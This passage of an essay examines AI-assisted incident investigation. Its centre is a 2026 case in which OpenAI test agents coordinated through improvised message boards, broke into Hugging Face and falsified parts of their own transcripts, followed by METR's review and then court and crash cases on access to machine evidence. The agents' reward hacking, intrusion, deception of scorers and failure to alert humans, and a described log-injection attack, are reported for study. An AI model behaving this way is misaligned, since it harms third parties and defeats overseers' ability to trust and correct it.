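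In a real incident, someone first has to notice that something is wrong. In the generative AI cloud services that Yan and colleagues (2025) studied, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 percent of incidents. Sidhu and colleagues write that providers may be unable to detect harm that is spread thinly over many people. GPT-4o's flattery was such a problem. No service had crashed, and OpenAI could not have given an agent half an hour of telemetry and asked it which component was at fault.

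Researchers also discard awkward cases. Bi and colleagues screened 542 failures and rejected 194. The most common reasons were that the system had not been healthy beforehand (69 cases) and that neither an AI judge nor an automatic check could find any evidence of the fault (56 cases). They also excluded failures with several simultaneous faults. These rules are sensible for a benchmark, because a test needs a definite answer that the evidence can support, but investigators cannot refuse an incident because logs are missing or two things broke at once. Using 0.889 as the value of p for real incidents would therefore be a mistake.

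Some older benchmarks were so simple that high scores meant little. Bi and colleagues mention audits in which simple rules, or guesses that ignored the telemetry, did well on a few of them. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) argues that such tests may have led researchers to overestimate their methods. Its dataset contains 1,430 validated cases, drawn from 9,152 planted faults. It includes faults that spread through a system in complicated ways, but all of its faults belong to 25 types that the researchers had thought of in advance.

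AI can find the cause of a failure much more often when it knows what usually goes wrong. Gopal and Krishnan's system solved 14.1 percent of the cases from one installation of an online marketplace. They then had an AI extract rules, such as which measurements distinguish one fault from another, from failures at a second installation of the same software. With those rules, the system solved 35.9 percent of the cases from the first installation, compared with 24.4 percent when it used rules that the researchers had prepared with an AI coding assistant. The detailed five-step procedure in the system's instructions did not seem to help. The system solved 22 cases without the procedure or any rules, compared with 11 with the procedure alone, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

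Huang and colleagues found something similar when they added software that collects lessons from past diagnoses. The average score across four models and two benchmarks rose from 36.1 to 59 percent. The engineer who had wrongly blamed the database also learned from past diagnosis. When another service raised a similar alert six days later, the engineer went straight to the processor readings and soon found the faulty container.

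These gains depend on earlier failures with known causes. An unprecedented incident resembles few or none of them, and lessons from familiar incidents could suggest the wrong cause. An engineer who meets a new kind of failure has the same problem, but can ask the people who built the system what they changed. An agent can do this only if the company lets it contact them and they know the answer.

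Cloud benchmarks also rarely include an attacker. Budichenko describes an attack in which someone gets an application to write a malicious command into its log. When an AI agent reads the log to investigate, it may carry out the command and leak passwords or customer data. An attacker could presumably use the same method to make the agent blame a component that didn't cause the failure. A false log entry might also mislead a person, but a person would be unlikely to carry out a command found in a log.

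Errors are also harder to detect when nobody planted the fault. In a benchmark, a program compares each answer with the known cause. When METR's analysis agents made errors about the July 2026 break-in, there were no known answers to check their work against.

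## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in a sealed test environment. Flaws in the test made many tasks impossible, and some agents looked for ways to cheat the program that scored them. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 of these took part in breaking into Hugging Face, where they obtained credentials, private data and four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

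Hugging Face investigated using the traces the agents had left on its systems. OpenAI used its records of what its agents had done, including their visible reasoning. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, worked with the records OpenAI gave them. The three investigations relied on AI to very different degrees, and some of the worst problems had nothing to do with AI.

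### Hugging Face's reconstruction

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, three days after the company shut the intruder out. Language models sorting through the company's security alerts had found the pattern that revealed the break-in. Analysis agents then read a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours and would usually have taken days.

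That estimate is plausible. If a person needs 30 seconds to read and classify each action, 17,000 actions take about 142 hours, or three working days for a team of six. Hugging Face's staff could therefore have done the work without AI, but an intruder who still holds valid credentials can do a lot of damage in three days.

Hugging Face had first tried leading commercial models. The investigation required showing the model the attacker's actual commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety filters blocked these requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the log inside the company. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported the refusals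 a few days later. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advised security teams not to assume that their tools will work on real attack material. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safety measures on commercial models.

METR ran into similar filters when it began work at OpenAI two weeks later. OpenAI let the investigators use GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters, which METR describes as crucial. So the company under investigation decided whether the investigators' main tool would work. Hugging Face did not need anyone's permission because it ran a downloaded model on its own machines.

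Hugging Face did not report how often its own agents made mistakes, but evidence from the attacking side later supported two of its findings. Hugging Face had concluded from its logs that an autonomous system of AI agents carried out the break-in from start to finish, and OpenAI's records confirmed this. Hugging Face also said it cut off the intruder on 13 July, and METR found in the attacking agents' transcripts that they lost access then. This evidence is better than a second AI reading of the same logs would have been, because a mistake in Hugging Face's logs could not have affected OpenAI's records.

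On 16 July, Hugging Face did not know which model the attacker had used or whose agents were involved. It followed its disclosure with a technical timeline on 28 July. Willison (2026) called the timeline extremely detailed in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*.

### Connecting the two cases

OpenAI did not know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its own research systems, but at first nothing linked the activity to Hugging Face.

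On 20 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face linked the intrusion to the agents. OpenAI's investigators had preserved files from an account the agents had been using on an outside storage service, and they found Hugging Face credentials in those files. They told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials because its own investigation had shown that the intruder had them. Hugging Face then reported that its investigation had also found the same storage account, along with the network name of one of OpenAI's internal systems.

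People could compare all three of these clues directly, without trusting a summary, so the conclusion did not depend on AI even if AI helped find the clues in either company's files. The matching credentials alone would not have been enough to identify the intruder, because the agents had found some of theirs on the public internet, where a different intruder could have found them too. But an unrelated intruder would have been much less likely to also use the same storage account and leave behind the name of an OpenAI system.

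The two companies had to talk to each other because Hugging Face could not have known what the storage account meant to OpenAI, and OpenAI could not see which credentials Hugging Face had replaced. An analysis agent, however capable, would have had the same difficulty with access to only one company's records.

OpenAI's staff had nearly found the problem more than three weeks earlier. On 27 June, after an alert, they traced unusual network activity to an earlier run of the same test and found that agents were using an internal software store as an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the store broke down under the agents' traffic, another investigation found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI fixed the weakness and restarted the tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still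 did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. Within a day of the restart, agents had built a new message board.

People had correctly identified the message board before the attack on Hugging Face began, but nobody with the authority to act understood what it meant. This was arguably the most damaging failure of the incident, and reliance on AI did not cause it. Shappell and Wiegmann would look for its causes in supervision and the organisation. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It is separately reviewing how it handles such incidents in training and testing.

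OpenAI also brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. An independent investigator doesn't answer to the company and can publish what it finds. CrowdStrike didn't meet that standard because it was assisting OpenAI's lawyers. METR and Redwood Research came closer, although critics dispute how close.

### More evidence than anyone could read

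METR's investigators were Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt, who is from Redwood Research. They had planned one two-day visit to OpenAI's offices at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the investigators' 91-page analysis and OpenAI's 37-page report both came out on 26 August.

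By the end, they had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording the actions and reasoning of one agent's run, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted on the message board. Most transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens (the pieces of words in which models read and write). OpenAI did not allow METR to publish exact lengths, but an assumed average of 3 million tokens gives an idea of the load:

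1,300 × 3,000,000 = 3.9 billion tokens

At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 2.9 billion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need 195,000 hours to read them, or nearly 100 working years of 2,000 hours each. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the transcripts to about 10,000 novels. At 90,000 words per novel, reading them would take about 30 working years, which is still far too long for an investigation.

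If the three investigators had read for 12 hours a day on all six days, they would have finished fewer than one and a half transcripts of the assumed length. METR concluded that a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in that time without AI.

With more people and more time, investigators could in principle avoid depending on AI. A hundred readers could finish in about a year, and the NTSB can take that long to investigate a plane crash. But each reader would have read only 13 transcripts, and much of what METR wanted to know, such as how hundreds of agents divided up the work, can be learned only by comparing many transcripts. The readers would have had to summarise their transcripts for one another, and those summaries could also contain mistakes.

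The messages alone were more manageable. About 63,000 were not files, and at ten seconds each, three people could have read them in roughly two weeks. But the agents wrote in a compressed shorthand that was hard to interpret without the surrounding transcripts. The investigators first thought one recurring label referred to a phase of a project. On their third visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had been directing many of the others.

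### What the analysis agents did

The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. They ran analysis agents that often managed large groups of other agents. OpenAI supplied roughly $400,000 worth of model credits and, on the last visit, let them process up to 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, one pass through transcripts of the assumed length would take about ten minutes.

Their main method was a sweep, in which the model searched every transcript for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people. It listed the relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of others, looked some of them up in the transcripts, and wrote a report. METR ran twelve sweeps. The investigators also read many messages and parts of many transcripts themselves, though an analysis agent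 had picked out most of those parts.

The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which would take about 27 hours to read at 400 words a page. METR found the analysis hard to understand and often poor at highlighting what was important. For three of the twelve sweeps, including the one about agents evading security checks, the investigators had too little time to properly read even the agents' final summaries.

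Albergotti reports that Greenblatt semi-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". But the investigating agents did useful work that people could not have done in six days. For example, they helped establish that over 90 percent of the agents active on the message board during the attack had taken part in it, and that none of the agents tried to alert a human.

### Checks on the evidence

The most successful check had a narrow aim, which was to estimate how much of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. On the second visit, METR had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had mostly selected by searching for signs of the attack. An analysis agent took 100 random messages from the message board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and it found the agents that wrote only three of those.

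OpenAI repeated the search more carefully and found six authors. It then traced a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30 percent of the agents' activity. METR's agent had missed half of the authors it could have found, but it was right that most of the evidence was missing. OpenAI then put together the much larger set for the third visit.

METR traced another 100 messages through that set. This time an analysis agent found the exact action that produced each of 93 messages and the likely author of six more. METR concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the message board's activity, though with one miss in 100, the true share could be as low as about 95 percent. Many transcripts had gaps or ended early, so METR estimated that it could see a bit over 90 percent of the activity.

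A person can check a claimed match without trusting the agent by opening the transcript and looking for the message. Long and Allspaw's questions about AI summaries call for this kind of test. The test reassured the investigators and also exposed a gap, which OpenAI then largely filled.

METR also checked its timeline. The transcripts gave approximate times for the beginning and end of each run but none for individual actions. With help from analysis agents, METR estimated these from moments when an agent happened to see the time. It then asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. METR's times were accurate to within seconds for the ten actions with a clock reading in the transcript, and to within minutes for the ten that fell between readings. In a larger test on about 139,000 known times, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours off. The timeline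 is good enough to show when hundreds of agents turned to Hugging Face, but it often can't show which of two agents had an idea first.

Both checks concern whether the evidence was complete and in the right order. They do not show whether the analysis agents understood it.

### Errors and generous summaries

The agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An agent that METR had asked to look for anything interesting made many claims that proved unfounded when people examined them, although it did find some real conflicts between agents. METR expects that other errors remain.

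How the investigators worded a question could also change the answer. A sweep that seems to have applied a narrow definition found that at least 20 percent of the agents had shown clear interest in tampering with their own records. Earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50 percent.

GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made the change look harmless. The analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked a second analysis agent to review the case, and it suggested that the first had perhaps been too harsh, partly because the agent that submitted the change had approval from "the board". That approval came from the other agents taking part in the attack, who had posted it on their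 message board.

The second opinion made the account worse. Both opinions came from OpenAI models that read the case in much the same way, and a shared error like this is more serious than a simple misreading. METR caught the error because people looked at the underlying behaviour. It says many other anecdotes in its report rely on summaries that nobody had time to check in depth, and that these may make the agents look better behaved or more impressive than they were.

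The analysis model may also have lied. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and reading about agents that helped one another might have made it more inclined to help them too. METR noticed no specific lie, but it could not rule out deception and was not confident that it would have detected any. The generous summaries don't prove bad intent, because a model that simply repeats the reasoning it has just read would also produce them. But an investigator who cannot tell which explanation is correct has to treat the model's account as potentially biased.

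Using another developer's model would have reduced this risk. When the investigators posted a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, on the forum LessWrong, readers asked whether OpenAI would have let them use Claude or an open-weight model. OpenAI might have objected to sending confidential transcripts to a competitor. Running an open-weight model on OpenAI's own machines would have avoided that problem, and Hugging Face had just shown that such a model could do forensic work. The open-weight model might also have missed things, but probably not all the same things.

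METR could also have measured the bias directly. The investigators could have closely read a few dozen excerpts in which they knew an agent had been deceptive, then counted how many GPT-5.6 Sol described honestly. This would have estimated its accuracy on the most important question, though not on deception too subtle for the investigators to recognise themselves.

### Findings that something did not happen

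People could check what the analysis agents found much more easily than what they had missed. One sweep for agents that had considered warning a human returned ten cases, of which METR judged only three to six genuine after review. False alarms like these take little effort to rule out, because someone can read ten excerpts in an afternoon.

Several of METR's most reassuring findings rest on a lack of evidence in the sweeps. METR found only weak signs that agents wanted to hide from people, and no sign that agents had managed to delete old entries from their transcripts. A reviewer cannot check such a finding by opening the entries cited by the agent doing the sweep, because there are none. Bono's security analysts had the same problem with emails that an AI had wrongly classified as harmless.

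People can test a negative finding by reading a random sample of transcripts. If a team reads 300 and finds no case of some behaviour, it can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all transcripts contain one. At the assumed length, reading 300 transcripts would take over 22 working years. Investigators could sample short passages instead, but they might miss deception that only becomes apparent over a whole run.

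The falsified entries show how easily a sweep can miss something important. METR found that agents had deliberately misrepresented what they did in entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent. Its first sweep for deception missed these entries. METR discovered them on the third visit, while following up an earlier sweep, and then ran a new one specifically for tampering. The new sweep also missed some cases, including one by the agent that had started the main message board, so the true share is probably higher than 7 percent.

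All the falsified entries that METR found were small tests and obvious once someone looked at them. In the reasoning METR saw, the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer that they expected to read their transcripts, although OpenAI was not using one. METR argues that if agents had also made large, undetected falsifications, it would expect to have seen intermediate cases, and it saw none. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the same sweeps would have found the intermediate cases.

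Having people read every word would not have solved this problem, because a false entry can mislead a person as well as an AI. Investigators need records that agents cannot alter, and in October METR argued that companies should protect their monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure. In this incident, Hugging Face's separate logs of what reached its systems were a partial substitute, because an agent that falsified its transcript at OpenAI would not have changed them.

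### Comparing the two reports

METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, but OpenAI used METR's findings in its own work and had supplied all of METR's transcripts. Their agreement on the main facts is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent investigations would be. They differ on some details, such as how many working Hugging Face credentials an agent found on 10 July. METR wrote that it found two, while OpenAI reported 14. They may have counted different things, and the difference hardly affects the conclusions, but readers could not have noticed it from only one account.

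The investigation also changed the explanation of why the agents attacked. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI first reported that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test. METR found that they seemed more interested in learning how the scoring worked. Many already had a way to produce the right answers but wrongly believed that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating.

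The difference affects what OpenAI should fix. Hiding the solutions better might have been enough if the agents were looking for solutions. If they were trying to get past a scorer on impossible tasks, OpenAI also needs to remove such tasks and find out why its models would attack another company instead of reporting that a task cannot be done. METR could support its explanation with quotations from the agents' reasoning, which people can read for themselves. However, written reasoning does not always match what drives a model's behaviour.

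### The dispute over access

OpenAI and METR agreed on the terms on 29 July. METR would answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test had contributed. OpenAI added the last question, and the others closely resembled questions from a general proposal that METR had published a day earlier.

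OpenAI also set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July. This left out the first message boards in May and the days after 13 July, when agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems. Platformer stressed that agents had gained full administrator access to a research cluster between 13 and 19 July, and that little was publicly known about what happened next. The terms also excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and repairs were adequate.

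METR could freely describe the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. OpenAI also gave feedback on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR's private report had contained more than a hundred, so METR paraphrased some of the rest. The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems. They also could not run the research model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had shut down. OpenAI said it had locked its own researchers out of the model as well.

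Many commenters on LessWrong thought these terms were unacceptable. One was glad that OpenAI had allowed the investigation but thought the team was far too small and the questions far too narrow. This commenter also thought that relying on a model that had taken part would fail badly if models really were conspiring. Another wrote that the result "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because OpenAI could edit it and could refuse to invite METR back. This critic praised the investigators, blamed OpenAI, and wanted investigators to have access like the NTSB's, by law if necessary. A third thought METR should have withdrawn once it was clear that the agents had begun coordinating before the period its transcripts covered.

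flyingpenguin's *METR DFIR Role* is harsher still. Its title compares METR to a Boeing lobbyist wearing an NTSB badge. It also treats the root cause as already known from METR's own report: 30 to 40 percent of the tasks were impossible, and the agents could have had full marks simply by submitting the answers they had worked out by cheating. Those facts do explain a lot. But impossible tasks would not have led to this attack if the agents had been unable to reach one another or the internet, or if OpenAI had stopped the tests in June. Someone still has to investigate why those safeguards failed, and METR's terms did not allow it to.

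METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and it did not want to discourage them from letting outsiders investigate the next serious incident. It admits that these concerns affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but says it stands by its substantive claims. It also says that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment apart from the model credits, and it praised OpenAI's staff for answering questions and sharing data during a busy period.

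The way METR's access grew partly supports METR. After its first visit, METR asked for a broader set of data, but offered to proceed without it if the report could state clearly what was missing. OpenAI chose that option because collecting everything would take too long. METR warned in its next draft that it had seen only a minority of the relevant activity, and OpenAI then confirmed the gap and supplied about 1,200 transcripts. Without them, METR would not have known about the falsified entries when it published. METR therefore obtained important evidence through cooperation, but only because OpenAI chose to provide it.

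OpenAI continued its relationship with METR after METR's often unflattering report. METR has since described a further project in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its models, and found several new ones. This is some evidence that OpenAI would not punish criticism, but it could still do so next time, and METR may have softened its report to avoid being punished.

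### Limits of AI and limits of access

METR's reliance on AI and its restricted access had different causes and would need different remedies, though the critics often treat them as one complaint.

| Limit on METR's investigation | Cause | What could have reduced it |
|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed errors in AI summaries | Reliance on AI | More checking by people |
| Possible deception by GPT-5.6 Sol | Reliance on AI, and the choice of model | A model from another developer |
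| Nothing on the days after 13 July | Access | Wider dates |
| No experiments on the main model | Access | Supervised use of the model |
| No account of how training produced the behaviour | Access | Wider questions and training records |
| Wording that readers could not check | Access | Fewer restrictions on quotation |
| Falsified entries | The records | Logs that agents could not alter |

The six days belong in both groups because OpenAI set the length of the visits, and the lack of time forced the investigators to accept more of the agents' work unchecked. With six months, they could have read the thousand pages of analysis, repeated the main sweeps with other models and followed every important anecdote back to the transcript. They still could not have read everything, since three people reading full time for six months would get through about 20 transcripts of the assumed length.

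The ban on experiments is harder to judge. Rerunning the research model under different conditions could have shown, for example, whether it would attack outside systems when its tasks were possible. But OpenAI had good reason to lock away a model that had just broken into another company, and any experiment would have needed better containment than the original test. OpenAI could have preserved the model for a few supervised experiments. One of the LessWrong commenters in effect suggested this by complaining that METR could not change one condition at a time.

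Wider access would also have increased the reliance on AI. When METR went from 285 transcripts to about 1,300, it understood the incident much better, but each investigator could read a smaller share of the evidence. If OpenAI had also given METR its records from May and from the week after 13 July, METR would have had to delegate even more of the analysis to AI. But the records METR had ended on 13 July, so even a perfectly honest and accurate analysis agent could not have used them to determine what happened on 14 July.

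## Court and accident cases: who could read the machine's evidence

METR's investigation had both restricted access and heavy reliance on AI, so it can't show which does more harm to accountability. Three older cases help separate the two. In each, a machine's record was central to deciding who was responsible, and a trained person could read that record without AI. The cases differed in who held the record and who had the skill to read it.

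### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Self-employed sub-postmasters run many of Britain's post offices. From the late 1990s they kept their accounts on Horizon, a system that Fujitsu built. If Horizon showed a branch should have held more cash than it did, the Post Office demanded the difference from the sub-postmaster and often prosecuted. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon.

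Sub-postmasters could see Horizon's totals, but not the code behind them or Fujitsu's internal records of known errors. Many later recalled that Post Office staff had told them nobody else was having such problems.

English law had just made it harder to challenge computer evidence. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required anyone who relied on such evidence to show that the computer was working properly. It was repealed in 2000, according to Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*. Courts then presumed that a computer had worked correctly unless there was evidence that it had not, a change Computer Weekly traces to a Law Commission recommendation. According to EWI, a body for expert witnesses, a defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have malfunctioned, and the prosecution then has to prove that it worked.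 But a sub-postmaster needed evidence of a fault to challenge Horizon, and that evidence was in Fujitsu's records.

The rise in convictions of sub-postmasters was a warning sign that people could see without access to the software. Mayer Brown counts 90 convictions in the 11 years before 1999, about 8 a year, and about 55 a year afterwards. Either sub-postmasters had become far more dishonest, or the new system was catching thefts that the old methods had missed, or it was reporting losses that had not happened. The figures could not show which, but they were a good reason to let someone independent examine the software.

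A civil lawsuit by about 550 sub-postmasters changed the outcome. They obtained Fujitsu's error records for their expert to study. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts and that Fujitsu staff could alter those accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal began to quash convictions, and an Act of Parliament quashed hundreds more at once on 24 May 2024. People had been able to understand Horizon's faults all along, and some at Fujitsu had written them down.

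The presumption still appears to be the law in England and Wales, seven years after that judgment. The government has accepted that Horizon proved it flawed, according to the Ministry of Justice press release *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*. In January 2025 the ministry asked for views on a replacement in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). The call for views closed that April, and the ministry had not posted an outcome by September 2026. People convicted on evidence from Capture, an earlier Post Office program, are still contesting their convictions, as Computer Weekly reports in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (2026).

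The ministry is cautious because trials would slow down if prosecutors had to prove that every device in every case was working. It wants any reform to cover evidence that software generates, including AI output, but not evidence that a device merely records. That distinction may be hard to draw. A self-driving car's video of a street is a recording, but its software generates the label "bicycle" for a shape in the video, and investigators may need both.

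Keeping section 69 might not have saved the sub-postmasters either. The Post Office could have called a Fujitsu employee to testify that Horizon was working, and the defence would have lacked the records it needed to contradict that witness. A right to see the error records would probably have helped more.

Investigators are also starting to use AI to find such records. British reforms are giving prosecutors AI tools for disclosure, the process of identifying material that the defence is entitled to see. Experts in Law360's *AI Disclosure Reforms May Shift UK Fraud Fight Tactics* expect the tools to ease the burden on investigators in economic crime cases and to lead to new disputes with defence lawyers. If an AI searching a company's files missed the company's list of known bugs, the defence might never learn that the list existed.

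### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The car had recorded what its sensors detected, how its software classified each object and the path it predicted for each. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out this record almost second by second.

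| Seconds before impact | What the software took Herzberg for | What it expected her to do |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stay still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stay still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stay still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travel along the next lane |
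| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stay still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Travel in the car's lane, directly in its path |

The software detected Herzberg when the car was more than 100 metres away, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded the record of where she had been and treated her as a new object, even though she was steadily crossing the road. Uber had also not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

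When the software finally detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the software calculated that it could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car only gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Anyone can check this explanation with school physics. The software allowed a maximum deceleration of 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 44.6 mph. At 2.5 seconds before impact, it was just under 50 metres from Herzberg, so a correct prediction even then could have saved her. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it had little more than 20 metres left and needed about 40 to stop.

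The investigators still depended on Uber for the data. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the group that studied the driving system consisted of one NTSB investigator, a senior Uber manager and an adviser from Volvo, which had made the car. Uber supplied a summary of the data and, at the investigators' request, a playback of what the sensors had recorded. The investigators used these to build the timeline. They also had video from inside the car, which showed the operator looking down towards her phone.

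Uber's statement about a later version of its software was harder to check, because an outsider would have needed that software as well as the crash data. The company ran the crash data through the later version and reported that this version would have recognised Herzberg 88 metres away and begun braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The NTSB attributed this result to Uber.

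The second-by-second record showed why the car did not stop, but the NTSB's findings went well beyond that record. The agency determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and a lack of measures to keep them attentive. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its system was driving, and had cut the operators in each car from two to one. Investigators learned about such decisions from company policies and from the people who made the decisions.

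The NTSB's investigation affected what Uber did. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, its software kept an object's history after reclassifying it and no longer waited a second before braking, and Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. Some of these changes came from Uber's own reviews, but the NTSB had raised safety problems with the company during the investigation.

It had much less effect on Uber's legal position. Streetsblog USA (2019) reported, about two weeks before the NTSB adopted its final report, that prosecutors had brought no criminal charges against Uber and that the company had quickly settled with Herzberg's family. In any case, US law bars the use of any part of the report in a lawsuit for damages. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She was arguably in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, although the NTSB found that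 an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

### The missing data in Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on. He dropped his phone and looked away from the road to retrieve it. The car ran through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

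The car's computer packed its crash data into a file that Tesla calls a snapshot. Tesla can turn a snapshot into an augmented video that shows what the software detected and what it planned to do. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car uploaded the snapshot to Tesla within moments and then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely did.

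About two months later, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took two of the car's computers, one of which contained the snapshot, to a Tesla service centre. The technician concentrated on the other computer and told him the data were corrupted. The Highway Patrol kept both computers until 2024 without knowing that it had the snapshot.

Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla and began asking for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla told them and the court that it had searched its servers and that the car had apparently never sent a snapshot. In August 2024 the plaintiffs got the car's computers from the Highway Patrol. Their team included a hacker, known online as greentheonly, who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart. He objected when Tesla suggested switching the computer on, because that could start a software update and overwrite the evidence. He worked from a forensic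 copy and within minutes found key data from the snapshot and confirmation that Tesla had received it.

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding and trying to destroy evidence. They asked the judge, Beth Bloom, either to decide the whole case in their favour or to treat it as proven that Autopilot was defective. In her *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), Bloom found that Tesla had possessed the snapshot all along and had been negligent in failing to find it, but she was not persuaded that it had deliberately withheld the snapshot or tried to destroy it. She ordered Tesla only to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and studying the data. She also found that the delay had not damaged their case, because they had the data more than three months before the trial.

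Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* states that the trial judge punished Tesla for "willful" violations in October 2025. That seems to be a mistake, because an earlier Electrek report attributes the October finding to a different Florida judge, in a lawsuit about another Tesla.

Both sides used the recovered video at the trial. It showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, while planning a path straight through the place where the couple stood. Tesla's lawyer argued that McGee would have had plenty of time to react if he had been watching. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that Autopilot should have warned him that the road was ending. At 62 mph, a car covers 170 feet in 1.9 seconds and 116 feet in 1.3. But an attentive driver would have seen the end of the road much earlier. The plaintiffs also said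 other data showed the car's radar detecting the SUV from over 350 feet away, almost four seconds before impact. The data showed what the car had detected, but the jury still had to decide what Tesla and McGee should have done.

In August 2025 the jury assigned Tesla 33 percent of the responsibility, which made its share of the compensation about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla asked for a new trial, arguing that evidence about the missing data had misled the jury (Fortune, 2025). Bloom refused to overturn the verdict and wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

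Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, which would reduce the total to about $170 million. The U.S. Chamber (2026), a business group, also filed a brief against the verdict in July 2026 and listed the appeal as pending.

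Recovering the data probably helped the plaintiffs, but it's hard to know how. The video may have persuaded jurors, or they may have distrusted a company that had lost it. They also heard evidence about how Tesla had marketed Autopilot. An anonymous person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data probably had a significant effect on the verdict.

### Access and skill

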